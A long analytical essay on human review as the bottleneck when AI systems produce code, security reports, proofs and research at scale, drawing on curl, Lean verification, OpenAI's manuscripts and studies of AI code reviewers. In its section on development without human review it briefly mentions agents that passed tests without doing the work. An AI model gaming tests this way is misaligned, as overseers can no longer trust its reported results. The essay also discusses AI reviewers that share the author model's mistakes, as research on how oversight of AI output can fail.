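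Most of the uncertainty comes from *A*. With the other inputs at their middle values, moving *A* from 30 minutes to 67 adds 37 minutes to *H*. Varying *R* across its full range changes *H* by 13 minutes, and varying the acceptance rate across its full range changes it by 10.

### An estimate for a volunteer security queue

curl's figures for mid-2025 give a very different result. They rest on Stenberg's estimate of half an hour to three hours for each of the three or four people who handled a report. In an interview for RedMonk's *How Daniel Stenberg, founder of cURL, is Navigating the AI Onslop*, he put the work at "a couple of hours" for each careless AI report.

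| Input | Low | Middle | High | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time per confirmed report, *A* | 2 hours | 4 hours | 8 hours | Assumed |
| Time per rejected report, *R* | 1.5 hours | 2 hours | 4 hours | Based on Stenberg's estimates; nobody timed the work |
| Share confirmed, *q* | 5% | 5% | 5% | Counted by the project |
| Result, *H* | 30.5 hours | 42 hours | 84 hours | Calculated |

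The high case assumes that four people each spend an hour on the average bad report. Stenberg's upper limit of three hours each would raise *H* to well over 200 hours, but he says only that this sometimes happens.

In the middle case, rejected reports account for 38 of the 42 hours. Halving the time per rejection would cut *H* to 23 hours, while halving the time per confirmed report would cut it only to 40. A project in this position saves much more reviewer time by dismissing bad reports faster than by handling good ones faster.

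By spring 2026 the team was confirming about 15% of reports. Stenberg's weekly email of 11 April 2026, for example, mentions seven new reports that week, one of them confirmed. If the times per report are unchanged, *H* falls from 42 hours to about 15. The team may still be struggling more than before, because reports were arriving several times as fast and its total workload grows. Two reports a week at the 2025 rate take about four hours of the team's time, and seven a week at the 2026 rate take about 16.

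Even 16 hours may be too low. Stenberg, who is only one member of the team, wrote in April that he was spending "hours per day" on reports (quoted in Willison, 2026). His hours probably include writing patches, which *H* leaves out. But good reports may also take longer to reject than careless ones. Many of the reports curl rejected in 2026 described ordinary bugs or unclear documentation, and somebody has to understand a real bug before deciding that it isn't a vulnerability.

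The result also depends on what counts as approved. Of curl's first 477 reports, 73 were vulnerabilities and 92 were ordinary bugs. With the middle times, *H* is about 15 hours if only vulnerabilities count as approved, and about eight if ordinary bugs count too.

### Costs and benefits outside the formula

*H* measures working time, not waiting time. At Meta, the median review took 2.5 hours from publication to completion, and a quarter of reviews took more than a day. The reviewer may have spent 20 minutes reading in either case. If a team's queue doubles but reviewers spend as long on each change as before, *H* stays the same.

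The measure also counts an hour of review the same whenever it comes. The 18 reports that curl received within 24 hours in May arrived on a national holiday, when Stenberg was mostly away from his keyboard. The team then hurried to assess them because it did not know when the next such day would come. If the same reports had been spread over nine weeks, they would have taken the same number of hours but caused much less disruption.

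Reviewers who skim can lower *H* but raise the total human time per approved change, because the faulty changes they approve take time to repair later. If a share *f* of approved changes are faulty and each takes *D* hours of human work to repair, the total is *H* + *fD*. Suppose reviewers halve their time per approval from 48 minutes to 24. If each repair takes eight hours, the saving disappears once the share of faulty changes rises by five percentage points.

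*H* also does not count the work that follows a confirmed vulnerability. Stenberg's email of 5 June 2026 said the curl team had thirteen confirmed vulnerabilities waiting to be announced.

*H* includes the time reviewers spend learning the code but does not credit that learning for making later reviews faster. A developer who spends an hour reviewing a change to an unfamiliar part of the system may need only half an hour for the next change there.

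### Which data would help most

For companies, the most useful missing number is the time reviewers spend on each approved change, with AI-written and human-written changes listed separately. Meta's review tool already records how long reviewers have a change open, so Meta, at least, could calculate it. A published median in minutes would narrow the estimate more than any further count of comments. The calculation would need to subtract time when the page is open but nobody is reading, and add time reviewers spend testing elsewhere.

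For a volunteer queue, the time per rejected report matters most. curl now gets more than one report a day and rejects most of them, so if each team member logged their hours for a month, the log would cover about 25 rejected reports. A few very long disputes could still distort the average, so the log should show the time for each report as well as the total.

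## Mathematics and science when results outnumber checkers

People have to judge most submissions at curl and in company software teams, but computers can do much of the checking in mathematics. Mathematics can therefore help show whether AI produces work faster than any method can check it, or only faster than people can.

Human checking can take years. In 2013 Harald Helfgott announced a proof that every odd number greater than 5 is the sum of three primes. The first version had problems, and the argument grew to more than 500 pages. According to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, a computer check confirmed the proof in November 2026.

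### What Lean does

Mathematicians normally write proofs in prose and leave out steps that a specialist can fill in. A formal proof breaks the argument into steps so small that a computer can check each one. Lean is a programming language for writing formal proofs, and the most popular one among mathematicians according to Taylor's *Lean for the working mathematician* (2026). Its users share Mathlib, a library of definitions and theorems that people have already formalised.

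Formalising a proof used to be slow and tedious. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes a project on the prime number theorem, which concerns how primes become rarer as numbers get larger. Software engineers with a few free hours at the weekend would volunteer to prove one small part of the theorem.

AI made formalising mathematics much faster in 2026. In May, Meta published formal versions of 26 textbooks that turned out to be full of errors. In September, a group of Anthropic's agents formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, producing 13 million lines of code, and by November the company could do it in 30 hours. The startup Axiom Math then formalised the classification of finite simple groups, a result that spans tens of thousands of pages and that no single person had fully understood. Quanta Magazine reports that, while doing so, Axiom found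 96 minor errors in 47 published papers that had passed human review, an average of about two per paper.

Taylor writes that any mathematician with a subscription to a leading AI model can now verify their own papers. This moves checking to the author, as many of the Microsoft developers wanted for code, and can save the reader a lot of time. One mathematician refused to read a 12-page AI-written argument and asked for a Lean version instead. The 1,076 lines of code arrived four hours later, and the mathematician needed less than five minutes to confirm that they proved the claim.

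### What a person still has to check

Lean rejects a proof with a gap in it, but it can't check whether the theorem is the one the author meant. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, illustrates this with Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem says that *a*^*n* + *b*^*n* never equals *c*^*n* for positive whole numbers when *n* is at least 3. Someone might write this in Lean for all natural numbers, but Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts the statement as well-formed even though it is false.

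A mistake that makes a formal statement false does little harm because nobody can prove the statement, but a mistake that makes the theorem too easy to prove is more dangerous. If the conditions in a statement contradict each other, for example, Lean will accept a short, valid proof even though the theorem applies to no actual case.

For some theorems, even the statement takes a long time to check. A draft formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, needs more than 10,000 lines of definitions that Mathlib lacks. Axiom's statement of the classification relies on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Reading them at 100 lines an hour would take 56 hours, and the post's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them all carefully. The best evidence that the definitions are right is that Axiom's code proves the theorem, since a wrong definition would probably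 have made the theorem false.

Somebody also has to run the check, which can require a powerful computer. When Anthropic asked the same author to look at its 13 million lines on Fermat's Last Theorem, the author's computer ran out of memory, and Anthropic had to lend a machine with 96 processor cores. Lean itself can contain errors, so people also check important results with independently written programs. In 2026, Lean's developers fixed an error that could have let a false proof through.

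### The Riemann hypothesis in a day

The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, is the conjecture that all the zeros of a certain function, apart from some trivial ones, lie on a single line. It gives the best possible limit on how far the number of primes can differ from its expected value. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof found with the company's AI model Claude. Maier (2026) writes in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that the release consisted of a four-page note and 17 million lines of Lean code, with no paper.

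A person reading 500 lines an hour would need 34,000 hours, or about 17 years of full-time work, to read the code once. Yet the next day the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct. Dozens of people had compiled the code. Two tools confirmed that it proved Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis, which experts had already vetted. Several independent programs then checked the proof, including two that have themselves been formally proven reliable.

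Rubinstein (2026) describes a separate check on computers at the University of Waterloo in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*. It also finished without errors on 21 November. Rubinstein used Claude to run it, but ordinary proof-checking software checked the proof, so the result doesn't depend on Claude's judgment.

The Riemann hypothesis was close to an ideal case. Its statement is short and uses definitions that specialists had already examined, and its fame attracted volunteers with powerful computers. But a person still had to establish what the theorem stated. Unlike in software review, where ten times as much code usually means ten times as much to read, this work would have taken no longer if the proof's code had been twice as long.

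Understanding the proof is taking longer. By 22 November Rubinstein had written a 265-page draft guide with the help of three AI tools. It reduces the Riemann hypothesis to thirteen further hypotheses, none of which the draft proves outright, and lists what remains to be written up. A version with only 76,000 lines appeared on 25 November and also passed Rubinstein's checks. A person could read it in about four weeks at 500 lines an hour, but reading formal code line by line is a poor way to learn why a theorem is true.

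### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems, all by an unreleased model. OpenAI says in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that the average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) very roughly estimate in *On mass-produced math* that this cost $100 to $1,000 per result. A specialist who needed one working week per manuscript would take about 15 years to read them all.

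About 45% of the manuscripts came with some Lean code. Other counts are lower. Leech and colleagues found complete formal proofs for 42%, and Quanta Magazine reported about a third. The code may cover only part of a paper. Xena counts 290 theorems with Lean code and finds that in about 38 cases the code doesn't state the paper's main result. One manuscript presents a proof of an algebra conjecture open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary, and OpenAI had not claimed that the code proved more.

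Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others depended on. None of the three had Lean code. By 10 October OpenAI had also repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research at this level. Those 17 manuscripts are about 2% of the total, but the true share with errors could be higher because four days is too short to find every error in 722 manuscripts.

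This is more serious when papers depend on each other. The manuscript on Hilbert's tenth problem for fractions, which asks whether an algorithm can always tell if an equation has a solution in fractions, relies on two other new results from the same release. If each of the three had an independent 95% chance of being right, there would be an 86% chance that all three were right. A reader who checks only the Hilbert manuscript can miss an error in either of the others.

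The remaining results seem to get checked faster when they attract more interest. OpenAI's release included a proof that none of the zeros in the Riemann hypothesis lie in part of the region where they might have been. Its formal statement is nine lines long, and somebody outside OpenAI replicated the Lean check within four days. Five weeks after the release, Xena reported that, for many other manuscripts, nobody had yet systematically done the necessary tests. The post adds that nothing prevents people from doing them, and it gives no reason to expect failures.

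Checking the formal statements may not take long. About 252 theorems have Lean code for their main result, excluding the 38 incomplete cases. At an hour per statement, one expert could check them in a little over six weeks, though statements that need thousands of lines of new definitions would take far longer. The more than 400 manuscripts without Lean code are a bigger problem. They need either a human referee or a formal version, and OpenAI says it will add formal versions as it obtains them.

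The people best placed to read the manuscripts are often those whose ideas appear in them. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer recognises one of his favourite techniques in the solutions to two very different problems. Few others could have spotted it as quickly. A human specialist can help with only a few of the 372 problems, whereas a computer can check results in any field. According to Constantin's *OpenAI maths release* (2026), mathematicians advising OpenAI called the release "the beginning, not the completion". The company has promised to fund workshops on understanding the major results.

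### Is a checked proof enough?

On 11 September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published the declaration *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accept that AI can solve important open problems. According to *25位菲尔兹奖得主联合警告* (2026), a report by the Chinese business news outlet Yicai (第一财经), they object that AI companies treat solved problems as the goal, while mathematicians treat them as a means to understanding and a rough measure of it. Solutions used to bring new methods, which people explained in talks, simplified and eventually taught to students.

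The medallists also complain that companies rush to announce results without writing them up properly, identifying the new ideas or crediting earlier work. And they worry about training, because students develop as researchers by working on problems. The declaration had more than 7,000 signatures within a week.

Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, expects these objections to become less convincing over time. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), Nguyen agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but argues that what counts as understanding has changed before. The classification of finite simple groups was already too long for any one mathematician to absorb. Interpreting an AI's proof may also take many people, which Nguyen doesn't see as necessarily a flaw. Nguyen's employer builds such systems, but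 the historical point is sound. However, human authors wrote each part of the classification and could explain it, whereas parts of an AI-written proof may have no human author.

In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Aaronson (2026) rejects a group's complaint that mathematicians never asked OpenAI for these results. But Aaronson also expects the results to become useful once people understand the ideas in them, and says this is a reason to keep human understanding central, unless people are happy to leave understanding to AI too. AI can build on results without waiting for people to read them. For example, four other manuscripts in OpenAI's release cite its theorem on zeros.

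Whether people remain the bottleneck in mathematics depends on what counts as output. Computers can remove most of the limit on producing correct theorems, provided that somebody formalises the proofs and checks the statements. Faster checking helps only a little in producing theorems that mathematicians understand and can teach, because learning a new idea still takes a person's time.

Rushing formalisation could also create new problems. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) support large-scale formalisation but warn that doing it badly could cause lasting damage. Subtly wrong definitions in a library, for example, would make every later statement that uses them harder to trust.

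### Hypotheses waiting for experiments

Most of science has nothing like Lean. A computer can check the calculations in a paper on a new drug, but somebody still has to give the drug to patients and wait to see whether it works.

If AI speeds up finding hypotheses more than testing them, the backlog of untested hypotheses will grow, even if testing gets faster too. Suppose a laboratory used to come up with ten hypotheses a month and test eight, and with AI it comes up with 20 and tests 12. It now does 50% more testing, but its backlog grows by eight a month instead of two. An untested hypothesis takes up nobody's time until someone decides to pursue it, whereas a maintainer has to answer a security report.

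### More papers for peer reviewers

Journals and conferences rely on researchers to review each other's papers. At large AI conferences, submissions were growing quickly long before AI could write papers. NeurIPS, one of the largest, received about 3,200 submissions in 2017 and 9,500 in 2020, an increase of 43% a year. Growth then slowed to about 5% a year, to about 10,400 submissions in 2022, a few months before ChatGPT came out. NeurIPS received about 15,700 in 2024 and 21,575 in 2025.

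How much of this growth can be attributed to AI tools depends on the earlier period it is compared with. If submissions had grown 5% a year, NeurIPS would have received about 12,000 papers in 2025, some 9,500 fewer than it did. But growth averaged 28% a year from 2022 to 2025, slower than from 2017 to 2020, so it isn't unusual by that comparison. AI-assisted writing can't account for all of the 9,500 additional papers either, since ChatGPT's success also drew money and people into AI research.

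NeurIPS had 20,518 reviewers in 2025, almost one per submission. If every paper gets four reviews, each reviewer writes about four. Large AI conferences recruit many reviewers from their authors, so their capacity can grow with the number of submissions. Curl's seven-member security team could not expand so easily. Reviewers take longer to gain experience, however, so when submissions double in three years, many of the added reviewers are likely to be newcomers.

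The preprint server arXiv, where researchers post papers before peer review, can't pass the work on to its authors in the same way. In October 2025, its computer science section stopped accepting survey articles and opinion papers unless a journal or conference had already peer-reviewed and accepted them. The section said it was receiving hundreds of survey articles a month and that AI had made such papers quick to write. It also said submissions had been rising for years. A year later, Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* (2026) listed a preprint cap at arXiv among the week's news. If the cap works like GitHub's limit on open pull requests, it will make prolific authors choose what to post but do little about growth from new authors.

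## AI companies and the use of machines as reviewers

AI companies use their own models to write most of their code, so they run into the limits of review early. In June 2026, Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* that its staff were producing so much code that human review had become a new bottleneck, which it described as a sign of Amdahl's law. Staff who work with the newest models also come up with far more ideas for projects and tools than the company can pursue.

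### Eight times the code, then 45

In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged, up from a few percent before the company released Claude Code in February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, engineers merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. The company says this figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it counts lines and ignores their quality. When Anthropic polled 130 research staff in March, the median estimate was that they produced four times as much with the latest model as without AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

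Citing a securities filing, Infobae (2026) reports in *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September…* that daily code per engineer in the third quarter was over 45 times the 2024 level. That would be more than five times the previous quarter's level, though useful work probably grew much less.

Anthropic's engineers must have spent much less time reviewing each line of this code than they used to, and probably none on many lines. Google's developers spent an average of 3.2 hours a week on review before AI tools arrived. If Anthropic's engineers started from a similar figure and still spent as long on each line, reviewing eight times as much code would take them 26 hours a week, and forty-five times as much would take 144 hours. An automated reviewer based on Claude now checks every proposed change for bugs and security flaws before it can be merged.

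In October, Google DeepMind described a larger role for people. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet…* (2026), AI wrote most of the lab's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The lab reported no significant speed-up in its AI progress. But The News International reports that in late November Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains.

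The two companies' percentages are compatible because Anthropic counts who wrote the code, while Google DeepMind counts changes that needed a person. A change could raise both figures if someone describes the task in one sentence and an agent writes all the code. Neither figure measures how many hours people spent.

### From more code to more research

In July 2026, Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, estimated that Anthropic's eightfold increase in merged code implied that each of its researchers gets about 2.8 times as much done, even if AI helps only with coding.

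The estimate assumes that researchers used to spend half their time on code, that a new line is worth as much as an old one, and that people divide their time to advance their research as much as possible. In the simplest model, research output is multiplied by *M*^*β*, where *M* is the factor by which the amount of code grew and *β* is the share of time that coding used to take. With *M* = 8 and *β* = 0.5, research output grows by a factor of the square root of 8, or about 2.83.

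This model sets the elasticity of substitution between code and other work, *σ*, to 1. For other values, let *g* be how much faster AI makes an hour of coding, and *U* the increase in research output. Then

*U* = [*β* · *g*^(*σ*−1) + (1 − *β*)]^(1/(*σ*−1)) and *M* = *g*^*σ* / *U*^(*σ*−1)

Nobody outside the company knows *g*, but *M* is public, so the two equations give *g* and *U* for any value of *σ*. The last column below applies the same equations to the later figure of 45:

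| Elasticity *σ* | Hourly coding speed-up, if code rises 8-fold | Share of time now spent coding, if code rises 8-fold | Research output, if code rises 8-fold | Research output, if code rises 45-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23.3 | 17% | 2.75 | 3.7 |
| 1 | 8.0 | 50% | 2.83 | 6.7 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 | 12.2 |

For an eightfold increase in code, the elasticity of substitution between code and other work hardly matters. If code is worth little without other work, researchers spend less time coding, so they can produce eight times the code only if AI has made coding extremely fast, which leaves them plenty of time for everything else. If code can easily replace other work, they spend most of their week coding, and a smaller speed-up is enough to produce the same amount of code.

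The two effects cancel almost exactly by coincidence. Near *σ* = 1, the effect of changing the elasticity is proportional to (ln *M*)²/2 − ln *M*, which is zero when *M* is about 7.4. At *M* = 45, they no longer cancel, and the estimate ranges from 3.7 to 12.2. The newer figure is therefore much less informative about research output than the older one.

The result also depends on whether people can move to other work. In the layered model by Demirer and colleagues, unlimited code raises the next layer's output by only 26% when the share is 0.5 and the elasticity is 0.25. With the same values, Kwa's equations give about 2.5 times the output from an eightfold increase in code. Most of the difference arises because researchers use the time they save to do almost twice as much other work. A team whose programmers can't do the remaining work would see a gain closer to 26%.

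The most doubtful assumption is that new lines are worth as much as old ones. In METR's 2025 trial, ten developers added 1.2 to 2.6 times as many lines per task when they could use AI. Adjusting for the middle of that range, the eightfold rise falls to 4.4. With that reduction, a more cautious version of the model, in which AI speeds up unimportant code the most, gives 1.8 to 2.1 times as much research. Researchers may also write code because it has become fun, or build things they would never have bothered to make by hand. For example, Kwa has seen colleagues at METR make a diagram of all the dependencies between a project's tasks. Taking these doubts into account, Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5.

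Others at METR disagree. In a comment on the draft, Nate Rush accepted that a doubling is plausible but objected to concluding so much from one metric. Rush estimated the real increase in code at about 2.5 times, assuming that AI code is 1.5 times as wordy and that about half of it has very little value. The square root of 2.5 is about 1.6. Kwa also notes that Claude checked the mathematics but no second person did.

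In April, Anthropic estimated that AI had sped up its overall progress by well under a factor of two. That could be consistent with Kwa's estimate, because progress also depends on computing power. Under one formula Kwa cites, a 2.83-fold gain for researchers produces a 1.77-fold gain in overall progress.

The calculation counts only merged code, so it leaves out rejected drafts and changes still waiting for approval. An eightfold rise would have been impossible if review capacity had been fixed. But the count doesn't distinguish more efficient review from less careful review. If more faults get through, the code that later repairs them also counts as merged output.

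Kwa seems to treat review time as part of coding, in which case the estimate already allows for it. If review instead takes time from other work, the gain can be much smaller. Suppose a researcher used to spend 20 hours a week writing code, two reviewing it and 18 on everything else. If writing still takes 20 hours and review grows eightfold to 16, only four hours remain for everything else. With equal weights on code and other work, research output rises by a third instead of almost tripling.

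### What automated reviewers catch

If machines could take over review, review capacity could grow with the amount of code. Anthropic tested its automated reviewer on past code changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai, its chatbot's website. The company's engineers had missed all of these bugs.

The result doesn't show that the machine reviewer could replace people. Suppose people catch 80 of every 100 serious bugs and the machine catches a third of the other 20, leaving about 13. To do as well without human review, the machine would need to catch about 87 of the 100, and nobody knows how many of the first 80 it would find. Anthropic also gives no figure for false alarms, which take up engineers' time.

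Developers reject many of the comments they get from CodeRabbit, which was the most installed code-review app on GitHub's marketplace in March 2026. Lin, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?*, studied developers' replies to 31,073 of its comments in 239 projects. Developers accepted 36.4%, by changing the code or opening an issue, and rejected 56.3%. The other 7.3% led to a discussion. Developers rejected comments mainly because the comments were wrong, redundant, outside the scope of the change or inconsistent with how the project writes code. Comments about whether the code works were more often invalid than comments about how easy it would be to maintain.

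These percentages cover only the comments that received a reply, about one in eleven. Developers may have fixed the problem or ignored the comment without replying in the other cases, so the acceptance rate for all 332,693 comments could be anywhere from 3% to 94%. The data also end in September 2025, and acceptance had been rising since the tool's release.

Lin and colleagues suggest filtering out comments that developers would probably reject. Their best model reached an F1 score of 76%, which combines the share of its warnings that were right with the share of rejections it found. If the score refers to rejections and the test data had the same mix of accepted and rejected comments, a filter that predicted rejection every time would score 72%, so the model may add little.

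Use of automated reviewers is spreading. Nearly 80% of the firms in Chen and Stratton's data had tried them by March 2026. In *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026) identified 2.83 million pull requests by coding agents on public GitHub up to April 2026 and found an AI review on 8.8% of them. The number of these AI-reviewed pull requests rose from fewer than a hundred in the first quarter of 2025 to about 82,000 in the third. The first AI review usually came within minutes, which removes a wait but doesn't show whether the review was right.

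Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review*, studied 1.02 million reviewed pull requests in 207 projects to see what people do once an AI agent has reviewed a change. When an agent started the review or several agents took part, an agent usually posted a summary and a person answered with one short comment. In one case, a person who had not confirmed that the bug existed wrote, "I cannot reproduce the bug, but the change looks very reasonable to me," and the project merged the change.

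Zhong and colleagues found that reviews involving AI agents were faster than human-only reviews in two of the three groups of projects. In projects that adopted agents quickly, review time fell from 10.4 days per thousand lines of code to 5.9. However, this measure divides time by the size of the change, and changes reviewed with agents tended to be larger. If a 100-line change and a 200-line change both take a day to approve, the second counts as twice as fast.

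The study found no matching gain in quality. Most kinds of review that involved AI had more "review smells" (signs of a poor process) than human-only review. But the main difference was how often one reviewer handled at least half of an author's changes, which happens almost automatically when a project runs the same tool on everything. The study didn't count defects, so it can't show whether these reviews missed more.

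Even a helpful AI reviewer may not reduce people's workload. At Microsoft, Newman and colleagues found no link between using AI for review and finding it easier to keep up.

### When writer and reviewer make the same mistake

A reviewer helps most when it makes different mistakes from the author. Suppose an agent writes a faulty change one time in ten and a reviewer catches 80% of faults of every kind. Then 2% of all changes are faulty and get through. If half the faults instead come from a misunderstanding that the reviewer shares, the reviewer catches none of those and 80% of the rest, so 6% get through. Adding a second reviewer with the same misunderstanding lowers that only to 5.2%. In the first case, adding a second reviewer with independent errors would lower the 2% to 0.4%.

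In the calendar program, for example, a second agent could compare the code with the request for local-time reminders and find that they match, without knowing any more than the first agent about the traveller's medicine. A human reviewer could make the same mistake, but might notice the problem because they take such medicine or remember an earlier complaint.

Most AI reviews of agents' code come from the product that wrote it. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb found about 208,000 pull requests with an AI review from the same product and 45,000 with one from a different product. For GitHub Copilot, the same-product share was 95.7%. Using a different product doesn't guarantee an independent check either, because two products can run on the same model.

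There is no sign that these tools approve their own code without scrutiny. Three of the four reviewers that could be compared left 58% to 65% more comments per pull request on code from their own product than on other code. However, a few heavily discussed changes account for the gap, and the two sets of changes may have differed in size or difficulty. A reviewer that leaves more comments may also still miss serious faults.

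Nobody can measure shared errors from these records, because they don't show which models the products use or which faults the code really contains. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb propose an experiment that would put known faults into realistic pull requests and compare reviewers based on the same model, a related model and an independent one. Until someone runs it at scale, any estimate of the problem's size is a guess. Anthropic's test doesn't settle the question, since it seems to have covered mostly bugs in code that people wrote.

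Checks that don't rely on a language model can catch some errors that an AI agent and its AI reviewer both miss. A program that verifies formal proofs doesn't share a language model's tendencies, and a test that runs the code can fail even when both agents predict it will pass. But if an agent also writes the test or the formal statement, it can repeat the same misunderstanding there.

### Development without human review

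Some companies have removed people from code review. StrongDM, which sells software for controlling access to computer systems, instructs its agents that "Code must not be reviewed by humans," a rule quoted by Newman and colleagues. They also mention that OpenAI has built a system in which agents develop software with little or no human involvement. At one mid-sized company, management ordered teams to double their output with AI, and AI review then largely replaced human review because there was too much for people to read.

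By contrast, guidelines from the software-security organisation OWASP and from Debian, which maintains a free operating system, require a person to review every pull request. They cite security and the need for someone to be responsible.

There is little evidence on how well software development works without human review. Newman and colleagues cite online criticism of the quality of code published by systems that work this way, and note that much of the debate rests on vendors' claims and anecdotes. A useful study would compare similar products developed with and without human review, counting outages, security flaws and hours spent on repairs. A company that reports only how much its agents ship omits the figures that would show whether dropping review was a mistake.

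Dropping human review could still make sense for some software. The middle estimate for a company team was 56 minutes of reviewer time per approved change. If each faulty change takes eight hours to repair, dropping review saves time as long as the share of faulty changes rises by less than about 12 percentage points. Comparing time may be enough for an internal dashboard, but in a program that controls access to other companies' systems, as StrongDM's products do, one missed fault could do far more harm than eight hours of repairs.

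Teams that drop human review still need people to decide what the software should do and whether the tests capture it. The Qwen Team's examples of agents that passed tests without doing the work show the risk of relying on tests alone. These teams may still save a lot of time, because one good test can check thousands of later changes without a person reading each one.

### Judging research proposals

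Research plans are harder to test than code. In Drexler's model, AI critics remove weak plans before a person chooses among the rest, so the critics need to recognise which plans are weak. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can do this for AI safety research proposals.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, and ten safety researchers scored them from 1 to 5. Four researchers separately scored each proposal, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark contains 92 pairs of proposals for which a researcher felt strongly confident and scored one proposal at least two points above the other. On these clear cases, other researchers agreed with the preference an estimated 77% of the time.

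The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the expert on 60% of the 92 pairs. With so few pairs, the margin of error is about ten percentage points, so this is barely better than guessing. The other models did no better than chance. If a critic this accurate discarded one proposal from each pair, it would discard the expert's choice in four pairs out of ten.

Sarah Wang (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE…* that in a November rerun, two newer models scored near chance and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it. The rerun used too few pairs to rank the models reliably, but the results show no sign of progress over three months in which models improved at many other tasks.

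Some of the failures look fixable. Baig and colleagues found that models put too much weight on how directly a proposal answered the question that prompted it, despite instructions not to. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. Judging from its overall score, it got only about a quarter of the other 18 right. When the researchers removed the question, models improved by 17 percentage points on those 18 pairs. Swapping the order of two proposals could also change a model's stated probability by up to 25 points.

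The human labels have limits too. Before discussion, researchers judging proposals for the same question agreed with each other only 53% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* objected that people spent only about ten minutes on each proposal and that Fable 5 did very little reasoning, so neither gave a considered opinion. The timetable supports the first point, as it allowed six minutes of reading and four of discussion per proposal. Fable 5's score rose from 48% to 60% when it could reason for longer, which gives some support to the second. Another limit is that the benchmark measures agreement with experts, who may be wrong about which research would succeed.

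Human review was also a bottleneck in making the benchmark. A model wrote all 135 proposals, but four researchers spending ten minutes each on every proposal comes to 90 hours of expert time, or about an hour for each usable pair.

Models do much better when an experiment can show who was right. In *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026), models and human experts designed a series of experiments on eight AI research problems, and a separate agent wrote the code. The experts needed an estimated 2.3 times as much computing as the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, to reach the same score (plausible range 1.15 to 4.37). The experts' score was based on the best expert attempt at each task.

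Anthropic had a similar result in April on a safety problem with a clear score, that of how well a weak model can supervise a stronger one. Two researchers spent a week on it and closed 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results. A team of Claude agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined running time. People had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, so nobody needed to judge each of the agents' experiments. But the method the agents found didn't transfer cleanly to Anthropic's full-scale models, which nobody could have learned from the score alone.
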